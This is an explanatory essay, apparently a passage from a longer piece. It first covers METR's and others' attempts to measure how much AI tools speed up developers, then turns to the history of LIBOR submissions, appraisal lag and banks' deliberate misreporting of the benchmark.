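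METR does not trust these figures. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI because of a selection effect. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

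Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours each with AI, and the other two take 10 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI.

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 hours | 15.2 hours | 5% |
| Two tasks where AI helps most | 20 hours | 4 hours | 80% |
| All ten | 36 hours | 19.2 hours | 47% |

If the developer withholds the last two tasks, even a perfectly run trial will report a saving of 5%. That is correct for the eight tasks it includes, but the developer's saving across all ten is 47%. METR's method uses the logarithms of the times and counts every task equally, so it would report about 30% for all ten tasks, which is still far more than 5%.

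Developers could also bias the result after tasks were randomly assigned. METR (2026) reports that some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and that one finished none of them. If developers give up on the longest of these tasks, the average time for finished work without AI will be too short, and AI will look less helpful than it is. Time had also become harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

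METR's explanation relies on developers' beliefs about how much AI would help, because those beliefs determined which tasks they withheld. The first trial showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong. Most of the developers in that trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down on average, so refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves time. But they could tell which tasks AI would help with most, which is a good reason to think that the withheld tasks had larger savings than the rest, though how much larger is unknown. If the two withheld tasks in the example would really have taken five hours each by hand, the overall saving would be 26% instead of 47%.

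One way around this problem is to let everyone use AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 reached the eight-hour Opus result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. They could not hold back awkward tasks, because everyone was given the same one. However, the pilot measures only the improvement from one model to the next on a single task, not how long the task would take without AI.

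### Speed and value

Even a perfect memory would not settle how much AI helps, because people choose different work when they have AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) in a day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up the documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests a day.

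The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which is a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which is a gain of 50%. Both figures are correct answers to the question of how much faster AI makes the engineer. What an employer probably wants to know is how much more valuable the day's output is. METR shows that under some simplifying assumptions

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

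For instance, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The differences between the three measures grow as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and it is worth much less than the hours it would once have taken.

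The inequality assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each kind of work and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the first trial did not know this. METR accepts that mistaken beliefs could change the order of the measures, so the inequality can help interpret self-reports but cannot correct them.

### The 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions about value had lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

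METR expected speed to be higher than value, and was surprised that the gap was not larger. It gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI helps with nothing else, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it. This person could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, though the website may be worth very little.

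One could correct the survey using the error from the first trial. Developers in that trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the survey's figures by 1.5 would reduce the speed figure from 3 to 2 and the value figures to between 0.9 and 1.3. Nobody knows whether this correction still applies to new tools and other kinds of worker. But it suggests that even if the survey's respondents were as wrong as the developers were in 2025, AI could still have made their work faster, though it might not have made it more valuable.

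Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and they expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in the trial believed they were getting when AI was slowing them down. Most respondents did not maintain huge old codebases, so they may really have benefited from AI. But the similarity between the two estimates is not evidence that the respondents were more accurate than the developers.

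METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to work that it helps with more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people can learn to give more cautious answers, and an error measured in 2025 becomes a poor guide to the error in later surveys.

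METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described achievements that METR doubted AI agents could manage. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in the amount of output than in its value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

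None of the seven claims held up clearly, but this is limited evidence about the typical answer, because in any survey with random errors the highest answers tend to have the largest upward errors. METR also removed ten of the original 359 responses because they showed several signs of poor quality, such as contradictory answers. Checks like this catch careless respondents but miss mistakes that a respondent makes consistently.

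The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while METR's staff and their contacts were much more likely to take part. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to complete a long survey, although METR paid about 70% of the respondents.

### Counting code instead

Researchers can count what developers produce instead of asking them, but the result depends on what they count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using the whole range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, was associated with about 17 times as many lines of code, 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), 50% more projects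 and 30% more software releases.

A developer who claims to be three times as productive may therefore be roughly right about commits but far too optimistic about finished software. Some of the gain may be held up in code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made review a bottleneck, with longer reviews and more requests for changes. The person who wrote the code could honestly report a large saving without seeing the extra work it made for a colleague. Neither study assigned AI at random, so developers who adopted it may have been about to become more active anyway, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption.

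In June 2026, an American export control order accidentally created a better comparison by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

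That result is weaker than the title suggests. These developers were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua also found that developers had merged 95% of their own. A merge here mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, so it is close to a self-rating even though it looks like a measured outcome.

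In a separate experiment, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

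When several METR staff estimated at the end of the day how much time they had saved, all their answers were lower than the model's central estimates. Self-reports are therefore not always the most optimistic measure, though METR staff had particular reason to be careful.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days with output estimated to require more than 24 hours of work without AI rose from 2% in spring 2025 to 8% a year later. The three models that made the estimates agreed closely on which pull requests were bigger, but their highest estimate for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. Like the developers in METR's first trial, the models were much better at comparing tasks than at estimating how long a task would take without AI.

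### When self-reports help

Self-reports are most useful for things that people can observe directly. The developers in the first trial recorded their working time accurately, and only they could say whether AI had made the work less tiring. People can also say whether they would have done a job at all without AI, which can't be learned by counting commits. When METR checked eight pull requests by one of its staff, 3.5 of them were work that the person would have skipped without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Saying whether they would have done the work is also a guess, but it is easier than estimating how many hours it would have taken.

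Satisfaction is a poor substitute for time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) covers 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. More than 100 engineers reported saving over two hours a week but were still neutral or dissatisfied. Survey wording can also hide bad results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on coding assistants, points out that if a survey asks only whether people agree that AI made them faster, those it slowed down can disagree but can't report the slowdown.

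Trends in self-reported productivity can be unreliable even when the same survey is repeated. In a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools did not get worse during that time. Different people may have answered, or developers may have got used to AI and stopped counting the same hours as saved, much as some of the OECD's experts raised their standard between rounds.

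METR recommends that AI companies that survey their own staff, as Anthropic does, ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers. Asking about value is sensible. Asking managers or researchers is untested, and the economists and machine-learning experts in the first trial were less accurate than the developers. Managers may do better because, unlike those experts, they see what a team delivers.

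A company could use timed work to test whether staff or their managers are better at estimating how a newer model changes the time a task takes. It might give random groups of staff an older or a newer model for the same short task, as METR did in its pilot, and ask both staff and managers to estimate the difference in time before anyone sees the results. If the managers' estimates were closer to the measured difference on several such tasks, the company would have a reason to prefer their estimates for work it cannot time.

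## How LIBOR submissions drifted when lending dried up

A company that has to estimate how long some tasks take can still check its estimates against tasks it can time. The banks that set LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, gradually lost that kind of check as their borrowing almost stopped, but they kept estimating their borrowing costs every working day.

LIBOR was meant to show the average interest rate at which large banks in London could borrow from one another without collateral. Banks started using it in the late 1960s and 1970s to price large joint loans, and it later spread to derivatives, mortgages and student loans. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of contracts that used it at at least $300 trillion. Each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) changed the annual interest on a $100 million loan priced at LIBOR by $10,000.

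### The question and the average

LIBOR had separate rates for different currencies and lengths of loan, and for each currency a panel of banks answered the same question every morning. Until 1998, the question was about a hypothetical loan from one "prime" bank to another. After that, each bank had to state the rate at which it could itself borrow if it asked other banks for offers and accepted them, "in a reasonable market size just prior to 11 am". This wording appears in *ICE LIBOR Evolution* (2018) by ICE Benchmark Administration, the company that later ran LIBOR.

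The change made the answers harder to check against each other, because a weak bank and a strong bank could now give different answers and both be right. Previously, every bank was estimating the same number, so if two answers differed, at least one was wrong. Each bank was also now rating itself, since admitting that it paid more than its rivals made it look riskier, and some banks came to misreport deliberately.

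A bank had to submit a rate even if it had not borrowed that morning. If it had just taken out a three-month loan, it knew roughly what the next one would cost, but if it had not borrowed for that term in weeks, it had to guess what other banks would charge if it asked for a loan.

To calculate LIBOR from a panel of 15 or more banks, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions, averaged the rest and rounded the result to five decimal places, according to ICE Benchmark Administration's *Benchmark Statement*. If 16 banks submitted rates for three-month dollars, for example, the administrator averaged the middle eight.

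| | Submissions (%) |
|---|---|
| Four lowest, dropped | 2.70, 2.72, 2.74, 2.75 |
| Middle eight, averaged | 2.76, 2.77, 2.78, 2.78, 2.79, 2.80, 2.80, 2.81 |
| Four highest, dropped | 2.82, 2.85, 2.90, 3.10 |

The middle eight add up to 22.29, so their average, which is LIBOR for the day, is 2.78625%. If the bank at 3.10 had typed 31.0 by mistake, the result would be the same. Trimming protects the average against stray errors, but not against a bias that the banks share.

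### Two hundred estimates for every loan

Banks can estimate such a rate well if they borrow often, because each new loan gives them the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought experts need. That feedback became scarce during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when banks lent less to each other for fear that borrowers would fail before repaying. According to the Wheatley Review, the market stayed small partly because new rules pushed banks towards secured and longer-term funding, and because central banks supplied so much cash that banks had less need to borrow from each other.

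Bowman, Scotti and Vojtech (2020) estimated in *How Correlated is LIBOR with Bank Funding Costs?* that, in the United States, short-term unsecured borrowing of the kind LIBOR represented made up an average of 8% of the largest banks' liabilities between 2004 and 2008. By the third quarter of 2019 the share was less than 3%, and some of that borrowing was overnight or for a few days, so it provided little evidence of the price of a three-month loan.

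Some of the published rates had almost no lending behind them. *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017) describes one combination of currency and term in which about a dozen banks made just 15 transactions of potentially qualifying size in 2016. Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, called this an extreme example. Over about 250 working days, those banks would have made some 3,000 submissions, or 200 for every transaction. The average bank had little more than one transaction that year against which to check its estimates, and Bailey thought the banks' discomfort about submitting them was understandable.

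### Why judgement comes last

ICE Benchmark Administration took over LIBOR in 2014, and from 2018 it moved the banks to a procedure that ranked their evidence in three levels. At Level 1, a bank with enough eligible transactions reported the average rate on them, giving more weight to larger transactions and to those close to 11 am.

A bank without enough recent transactions for a given term used Level 2, deriving its rate from other transactions. It could adjust the rates on older loans for later market movements or interpolate between terms. For example, a bank that had borrowed at 0.70% for one month and 0.80% for three months could report 0.75% for two months.

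Level 3 was expert judgement. The bank estimated the rate at which it could fund itself at 11 am, using a method it had agreed with the administrator and evidence such as brokers' quotes and prices in related markets.

European law on interest-rate benchmarks sets a similar order. A bank's own transactions come first, then other parties' transactions that it has observed, then quotes that commit it to trade, and finally non-binding quotes and expert judgement. The order roughly follows what it costs a bank to be wrong. If a bank reports borrowing at 3%, it has agreed to pay 3%, and the lender can confirm it. A bank that gives a binding quote at the wrong price may lose money when someone accepts it. It loses nothing directly by giving a mistaken opinion, and an auditor can check only whether it followed its own method.

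Bailey also argued against relying on judgement indefinitely, because judgements are easier to manipulate than prices and because it was unclear how a rate that depended on them would respond to market stress.

Banks were still allowed to use judgement in their submissions because contracts needed a rate every day. ICE Benchmark Administration argues that because banks can fall back on judgement, the market is unlikely to become too thin for a reliable benchmark. This is a good argument that there will always be a rate to publish, but it gives little reason to think the rate will be accurate.

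Expert judgement was meant to be a last resort, but in the year to March 2020 it routinely accounted for a clear majority of submissions for three-month sterling, one of the most important LIBOR rates. The share of those submissions at Level 1 rose above 10% only once in that period, according to the Bank of England's *Interim Financial Stability Report* (2020).

### March 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic brought the stress that Bailey had worried about. In the week of 16 March 2020, no bank made a Level 1 submission for three-month sterling. More than half of the 35 published LIBOR rates had no Level 1 submissions, up from about a third the week before.

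Meanwhile, central banks were cutting interest rates. Three-month sterling LIBOR fell at first in expectation of the cuts, but then rose sharply. The Bank of England cut its rate by 65 basis points, yet in the following weeks sterling LIBOR stayed only 15 to 20 basis points below its February level. Three-month dollar LIBOR rose by more than 50 basis points in the second half of March, while official American rates fell by 100. At these rates, a British company with a £10 million loan at LIBOR would pay £45,000 to £50,000 a year more than if LIBOR had fallen as far as the Bank's rate.

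The rise may have been accurate. LIBOR compensated lenders for the risk that the borrowing bank would fail and for tying up their money for three months, and lenders normally demand more for both in a crisis. Investors were withdrawing cash from money market funds, which are important buyers of banks' short-term debt, so a bank that needed three-month money would probably have had to pay more to attract a lender. If so, the submissions were right, even though borrowers had reason to complain about being tied to LIBOR.

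On the other reading, banks had little actual borrowing to check their estimates against. They held plenty of cash and were under no pressure to borrow at these rates, so they had little chance to find out whether they could have borrowed for less. A submitter who guessed 30 basis points too high would have seen no evidence of the error. The Bank of England also thinks that a few small trades at high rates may have influenced submissions more than usual.

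Both readings could be partly true, but the evidence that borrowing costs rose is much stronger than the evidence for how much they rose. Investors did withdraw money from money market funds, but there were so few loans that nobody can say whether the true cost of borrowing for three months rose by 10 basis points or 50.

Other market rates don't settle the matter. SONIA, a sterling rate calculated from actual overnight loans, stayed close to the Bank of England's policy rate throughout. But lending overnight is much less risky than lending for three months, so SONIA and three-month LIBOR should diverge in a crisis. Forward prices implied that the gap between LIBOR and policy rates would mostly close within months. The Bank took this as a sign that the market was not working properly, but prices would have been the same if investors had expected genuine stress to pass.

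### Comparisons with what banks paid

Checking LIBOR submissions requires another record of banks' borrowing costs. King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, point out that when no bank is borrowing, the submissions are in principle the only source of information about what borrowing would cost. The most useful comparisons therefore come from the earlier crisis, when banks still made some loans to each other.

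Kuo, Skeie and Vickery inferred individual loans from the records of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Such methods basically match a payment from one bank to another with a slightly larger payment back. If one bank sends another $100 million and gets back $100.75 million 90 days later, the second bank has probably borrowed at about 3% a year. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Kuo and colleagues found fewer long loans, shorter terms and a much wider spread of rates.

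*Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) reports that Kuo's team then compared the banks' LIBOR submissions with the Fedwire rates and with the rates that banks bid for loans at Federal Reserve auctions. By these measures, LIBOR was 10 to 30 basis points too low just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman failed. At other times the differences were not statistically significant.

The auction comparison is striking because banks had to pledge collateral for those loans, which should have made them cheaper than the unsecured loans that LIBOR represented. The Fedwire comparison is less certain because computer methods for identifying loans can misclassify two unrelated payments as a loan. King and Lewis cite research suggesting that these methods can produce significant errors.

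A third comparison suggests that the problem lasted longer. Youle compared LIBOR with the Eurodollar bid rate, which combines dealers' bids for dollar deposits outside the United States. LIBOR represented the asking side of the same market, so it should have been higher, and before August 2007 it was 6 to 12 basis points higher. It then fell below the bid rate and stayed 10 to 40 basis points below it until late summer 2011. Youle cautions that many normal relationships between interest rates broke down in those years, so the gap doesn't prove that the submissions were false.

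Using the price of insurance against each bank's default and a model of the banks' incentives to misreport, King and Lewis estimated that misreporting lowered LIBOR by up to 35 basis points at the height of the crisis. Their figure depends on the model, but it is close to the top of Kuo's range. On this evidence, LIBOR was probably too low by tenths of a percentage point at the worst moments and may have been about right in calmer ones. The agreement in calm periods doesn't show that banks' estimates were still accurate in 2016, when there was even less lending to base them on.

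LIBOR also became less relevant to banks' total funding costs. Bowman and colleagues calculated how closely each bank's total funding cost moved with various market rates. For the largest American banks between 2014 and 2019, the average correlation was 0.58 with LIBOR and 0.73 with a rate derived from expected Federal Reserve policy. Total funding cost includes deposits and old debts, while LIBOR concerned the price of a new loan, so the lower correlation isn't evidence that the submissions were inaccurate. But even accurate submissions would have described a kind of borrowing that banks seldom did.

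One explanation for the low submissions of 2008 is that banks deliberately understated their borrowing costs. Another is that honest submitters started from the previous day's figure and adjusted it too little when costs jumped. Either would make LIBOR too low after a jump in costs, but slow adjustment would also make it too high when costs fell. Economists have studied slow adjustment most closely in commercial property valuations.

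### How appraisals lag

Office buildings seldom sell, so their owners pay appraisers to estimate their value, and index compilers combine the estimates. Geltner (1991), in *Smoothing in Appraisal-Based Returns*, presented formal models of how this process smooths out the movements of the market. The usual rule, as Francke and Vlaming (2026), in *Revisiting lead-lag relationships in commercial real estate property price indices*, state it, is

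reported value = a × current value + (1 − a) × last reported value

where a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the appraiser ignores the last report. If a is 0.4, a building whose value drops from 100 to 80 and stays there will have reported values of 92, 87.2, 84.3 and 82.6 in the next four periods. The appraiser is moving in the right direction every time but is still too high a year later, if the reports are quarterly.

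The last report contains part of the report before it, and so on back in time. With a = 0.4, today's report therefore puts a weight of 0.4 on the current value, 0.24 on the value one period ago, 0.144 on the value before that, and ever smaller weights on older values. The average age of the information is

(1 − a) / a = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 periods

The rule also makes the market look calmer than it is. Each reported change is a times the true change plus (1 − a) times the last reported change. If the true changes are independent of each other and have variance σ², the variance v of the reported changes settles where

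v = a²σ² + (1 − a)²v

which gives v = σ² × a / (2 − a). With a = 0.4, v is a quarter of σ², so the volatility, its square root, is half the true figure. A market that typically moves by 10% in a period will seem to move by 5%. Reported changes also have a correlation of 0.6 with the ones before them, so one fall tends to follow another in the index even if the market has no such tendency.

*Beyond the Three Approaches* (2026) puts the lag of American appraisal-based returns at roughly two to four quarters when the market turns. If the average lag is the same, appraisers gave current values a weight of only a fifth to a third each quarter.

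The rule can explain only part of what happened to LIBOR. Banks submitted every day, so with a = 0.4 the average lag would have been a day and a half. An average lag of about four working weeks would have required submitters to give new information a weight of only 5%. The rule can't explain March 2020 either, because it always moves a report towards the current value. LIBOR could have risen under it only if submitters believed their current borrowing cost was higher than the last figure they had reported.

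### Why careful appraisers make a slow index

An appraiser may be right to use old information. Two similar buildings can sell for quite different prices in the same month, so the latest sale is a noisy guide to what a third is worth. Averaging it with earlier sales reduces the noise but makes the estimate less current.

Geltner and Ling (2006), in *Considerations in the Design & Construction of Investment Real Estate Research Indices*, worked out the best compromise for an example. One comparable building sells in each period, sale prices scatter around true value by 10%, and true value typically moves by 2.5% a period. An appraiser who uses only the latest sale will typically be wrong by 10%. The best choice is to average the latest seven sales, which are three periods old on average. The typical error is then

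√(3.78² + 3.41²) ≈ 5.1%

where 3.78% comes from the remaining noise and 3.41% from the lag. Using old sales has cut the error almost in half.

Now suppose an index combines 35 such appraisals, each based on different sales. The noise mostly cancels, falling from 3.78% to 0.64%, but the lag remains because all the appraisers are behind the same market in the same direction. The index is wrong by about 3.5%, nearly all of it from the lag. An index calculated directly from the 35 latest sales would be wrong by only 1.7%, even though each sale is a much worse guide to value than a careful appraisal.

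| | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appraisal | 3.78% | 3.41% | 5.1% |
| Average of 35 appraisals | 0.64% | 3.41% | 3.5% |
| Average of 35 latest sales | 1.69% | 0 | 1.7% |

Each appraiser was asked to value one building and correctly chose the best method for that. Geltner (1997), in *The use of appraisals in portfolio valuation and index construction*, concluded that the best techniques for valuing single properties are not the best for an index, and suggested basing the index on statistical estimates from transaction prices.

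In more recent work, Francke and Vlaming argue that earlier studies were unfair to appraisers, because the transaction indices in those studies used later sales, which the appraisers could not have known about, to improve the figures for earlier periods. When they recalculated the office transaction indices using only the sales known at each date, the appraisal indices moved first in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. They think appraisers there now respond to other signs, such as changing yields and a lack of buyers, though they still find long lags in Germany and Japan.

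This is good evidence that judgement can be quicker than measurement in a thin market, but it doesn't show that the appraisals are up to date. The Dutch figures for 2024 include only 30 office sales, and an index based on so few sales has to rely on older ones too. The appraisal index may simply lag less than the transaction index.

The lag matters more when the thing being rated changes quickly. Suppose a panel estimates the longest time horizon of any AI model every three months, and each time moves its estimate 40% of the way from the last one to the current value, measured in doublings. Its estimates will lag by an average of 4.5 months. If horizons double every four months, the panel will report a little under half the true figure, however many members it has.

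In Geltner and Ling's model, old evidence is worth using when single observations are noisy and the quantity moves slowly. In their example, if prices scattered only half as much as true value moved in a period, the appraiser should use the latest sale alone. An organiser who plans to average many ratings can go further and ask each rater to ignore the previous round, because averaging will remove much of the extra noise. This works only if the raters draw on different evidence, as the 35 appraisers did.

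## Strategic reporting and withdrawal by LIBOR banks

The appraisers in Geltner and Ling's example were all trying to find the right value, but some of the banks that set LIBOR submitted rates they did not believe, for two separate reasons.

Banks had two motives to misreport their borrowing rates. One was to look creditworthy, since the administrator published every bank's submission along with the average. The other was to profit from contracts tied to LIBOR. A bank due to receive LIBOR on a large sum gained if the published rate was high, and a bank due to pay it gained if the rate was low.

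In the UK Supreme Court judgment *R v Hayes; R v Palombo*, Leggatt (2025) explains that misreporting for profit was harder to spot because its direction depended on the contracts the bank held that day, which outsiders could not see.

| | Looking creditworthy | Profiting from contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank wanted to change | Its own submission | The published average |
| Direction | Down | Up or down |
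| When | Mainly in a crisis | Any day |
| Who asked for it at Barclays | Senior managers | Individual traders |

### Barclays and the other banks

On 3 September 2007, early in the financial crisis, Barclays submitted rates for dollar loans of three different lengths that were 6 to 9 basis points above those of the next-highest bank. A Bloomberg columnist asked that day what lenders knew about Barclays that others did not. Senior managers then told the submitters to avoid rates high enough to draw attention.

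Youle quotes an American regulator's account of a telephone call at Barclays on 29 November. The submitters believed that 5.50% was the right rate for dollar loans of one particular length. Their supervisor warned that this would put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks and cause an uproar. The group decided to submit 5.30%, the same as another bank. One of the senior managers also told the British Bankers' Association, the trade body that then ran LIBOR, by phone that the panel's banks, including Barclays, were understating their rates because they feared standing out.

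The bank overruled its submitters' estimate, so this was not an honest error caused by having few loans to go by. The case also shows how understatement can spread. If all 16 banks believe the rate is 5.50% and submit 5.30%, none looks weaker than the rest, and the first to go back to 5.50% will look weakest. The published rate is then 20 basis points too low, even though all the submissions agree.

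Barclays later argued that it could hardly have lowered LIBOR, since its submissions were often among the highest and so were excluded from the average. Hou and Skeie (2014), in *LIBOR*, reply that a risky bank can understate its own borrowing costs and still report higher costs than its rivals.

The 20 basis points fall within the 10 to 30 by which Kuo, Skeie and Vickery found LIBOR too low after Bear Stearns and Lehman failed, but one telephone call can't show how much of that gap was deliberate. The first newsletter to point out that LIBOR looked low, in September 2007, blamed the shortage of loans and the slowness of banks to change their figures. Banks were slow to change them in Youle's data for 2005 to early 2011, where about 41% of submissions for three-month dollars were identical to the same bank's submission the day before.

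### Favours for traders

Traders at Barclays were already asking submitters for rates that would help their trading positions by early 2005, well before the financial crisis, and continued to do so until at least 2009. In March 2006 a submitter told a trader, "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting." The British regulator examined about 100 such requests and found that the bank's submissions were consistent with them about 70% of the time. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, because a submitter who ignored a request for a low rate would still sometimes submit one.

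Leggatt describes a case from Deutsche Bank in November 2005. A supervisor of traders in New York told the submitter in London that his team would receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion and wanted the rate to be higher. The submitter had planned to submit 4.29% but submitted 4.295% instead. The other seven submissions in the average were all 4.29%, so the published rate rose from 4.29% to 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, that increase is worth about $7,800.

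By September 2008, Deutsche Bank had calculated that it could gain or lose as much as €68 million from a one-basis-point change in LIBOR (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018, *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*).

### How far a bank would go

Youle modelled a bank that wants to move LIBOR but fears discovery. In his model the bank chooses its submission q to maximise

v × L − (δ/2)(q − c)²

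where L is the published rate, c is the bank's true borrowing cost, v is what the bank gains when L rises by one unit, and δ measures how costly it expects misreporting to be. If the bank gains from a low rate, v is negative. Because the difference between q and c is squared, a small lie is almost free and a large one is expensive.

LIBOR for a panel of 16 was the average of the middle eight submissions, so a bank in that group could move the rate by an eighth of any change in its own figure. Its best choice is then

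q = c + v/(8δ)

Take the 16 submissions in the earlier example, which gave a LIBOR of 2.78625%. Suppose that one of the banks that submitted 2.80% can really borrow at that rate, but must pay LIBOR for three months on $100 billion. If it submits 2.76% instead, its figure falls by 4 basis points and LIBOR by 0.5, to 2.78125%. The bank saves

$100 billion × 0.00005 × 1/4 = $1.25 million

If the bank had a larger position, it would want to go lower, but only up to a point.

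| The bank submits | Published LIBOR |
|---|---|
| 2.80% (the truth) | 2.78625% |
| 2.76% | 2.78125% |
| 2.75% | 2.78000% |
| 2.70% | 2.78000% |
| 2.50% | 2.78000% |

The fourth-lowest submission from the other 15 banks is 2.75%. If this bank submits a lower figure, the administrator drops it and counts the other bank's 2.75% instead. Going further below 2.75% leaves LIBOR at 2.78% but increases the risk of discovery, so a bank with a strong reason to push the rate down will stop at 2.75%. If several banks do this, their submissions bunch at the edge of the range that counts.

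Dropping the extreme submissions thus limits how far one bank can move LIBOR, but the bank that sends 2.50% has still lowered it by 0.625 basis points, even though its submission was dropped. The rule also doesn't protect the rate against groups. The administrator drops only four submissions at each end, so five banks acting together can move the rate as far as they like. Leggatt adds that some traders worked through brokers, whom submitters at many banks relied on for market information. A broker who suggested a slightly high rate to several submitters could raise their submissions without their knowing why.

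### Looking for the bunching

A bank worried about its reputation wants to submit a figure close to the others, but it has no reason to aim for exactly the fourth-lowest. Bunching at that point is therefore a sign that banks were trying to move the average. They had to guess where that point would be, but this was fairly easy because so many submissions stayed the same from day to day.

Youle fitted a statistical model to the three-month dollar submissions to estimate how much bunching to expect from honest banks. The model allowed banks' borrowing costs to move together, but gave no bank a lasting tendency to follow whichever bank was fourth. He then counted the submissions in the one basis point just below the edge. A bank trying to lower the rate should avoid that range, because submitting there adds risk without any benefit.

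| | Expected share of submissions | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| February to September 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Whole period | 10.5% | 7.1% |

Every gap except the one for the last period is far too large to be due to chance. But some of the missing submissions may reflect rounding rather than dishonesty. Banks rounded about two-thirds of their figures to the nearest basis point, so two banks with slightly different costs would often submit the same number, and Youle counts a tie as at the edge instead of below it. He chose a window of one basis point with this in mind, but his fitted figures are not rounded, so the comparison may still exaggerate the bunching. The test also can't identify which submissions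 were dishonest, because it works only on figures pooled over many days.

Youle then used a second model to estimate how different LIBOR would have been if no bank had held contracts tied to it. He found that the rate was about right before the crisis and about eight basis points too low from late 2007. This estimate covers only the effect of trading positions, not banks' efforts to look healthy. He puts the cost at $455 million for American cities and other local governments, which held about $500 billion of contracts tied to interest rates.

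The rate was still accurate in the years when the bunching was strongest, because banks' honest estimates were then so close together that no bank could move the average much. The gap between the lower and upper edges averaged 3.4 basis points in 2005 and 2006, and 48 basis points in the months after Lehman failed. When honest members of a panel disagree widely, a dishonest member can move the average further before its answer looks strange or is excluded.

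One remedy is to publish the median of the banks' submissions, which depends only on the one or two in the middle. In Youle's simulations, the median removed nearly all of the downward bias. An official review had dismissed such changes as unhelpful, but it assumed that banks would have submitted the same figures under a different rule. The median isn't always safer, because a bank that was fairly sure of being in the exact middle would have much more power over the rate than before.

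### After the investigations

Gandhi and colleagues looked for both motives in submissions from 2001 to 2012, covering four currencies and loans of one, three and six months. They couldn't see the banks' contracts, so they inferred the motives from share prices. If a bank's shares tended to rise when LIBOR rose, they took this as a sign that the bank gained from a high LIBOR. Shares that tended to fall when the bank's own submission rose suggested that it had reason to look healthier. They then tested whether these signs predicted the bank's submissions over the following month, allowing for its credit risk and other differences.

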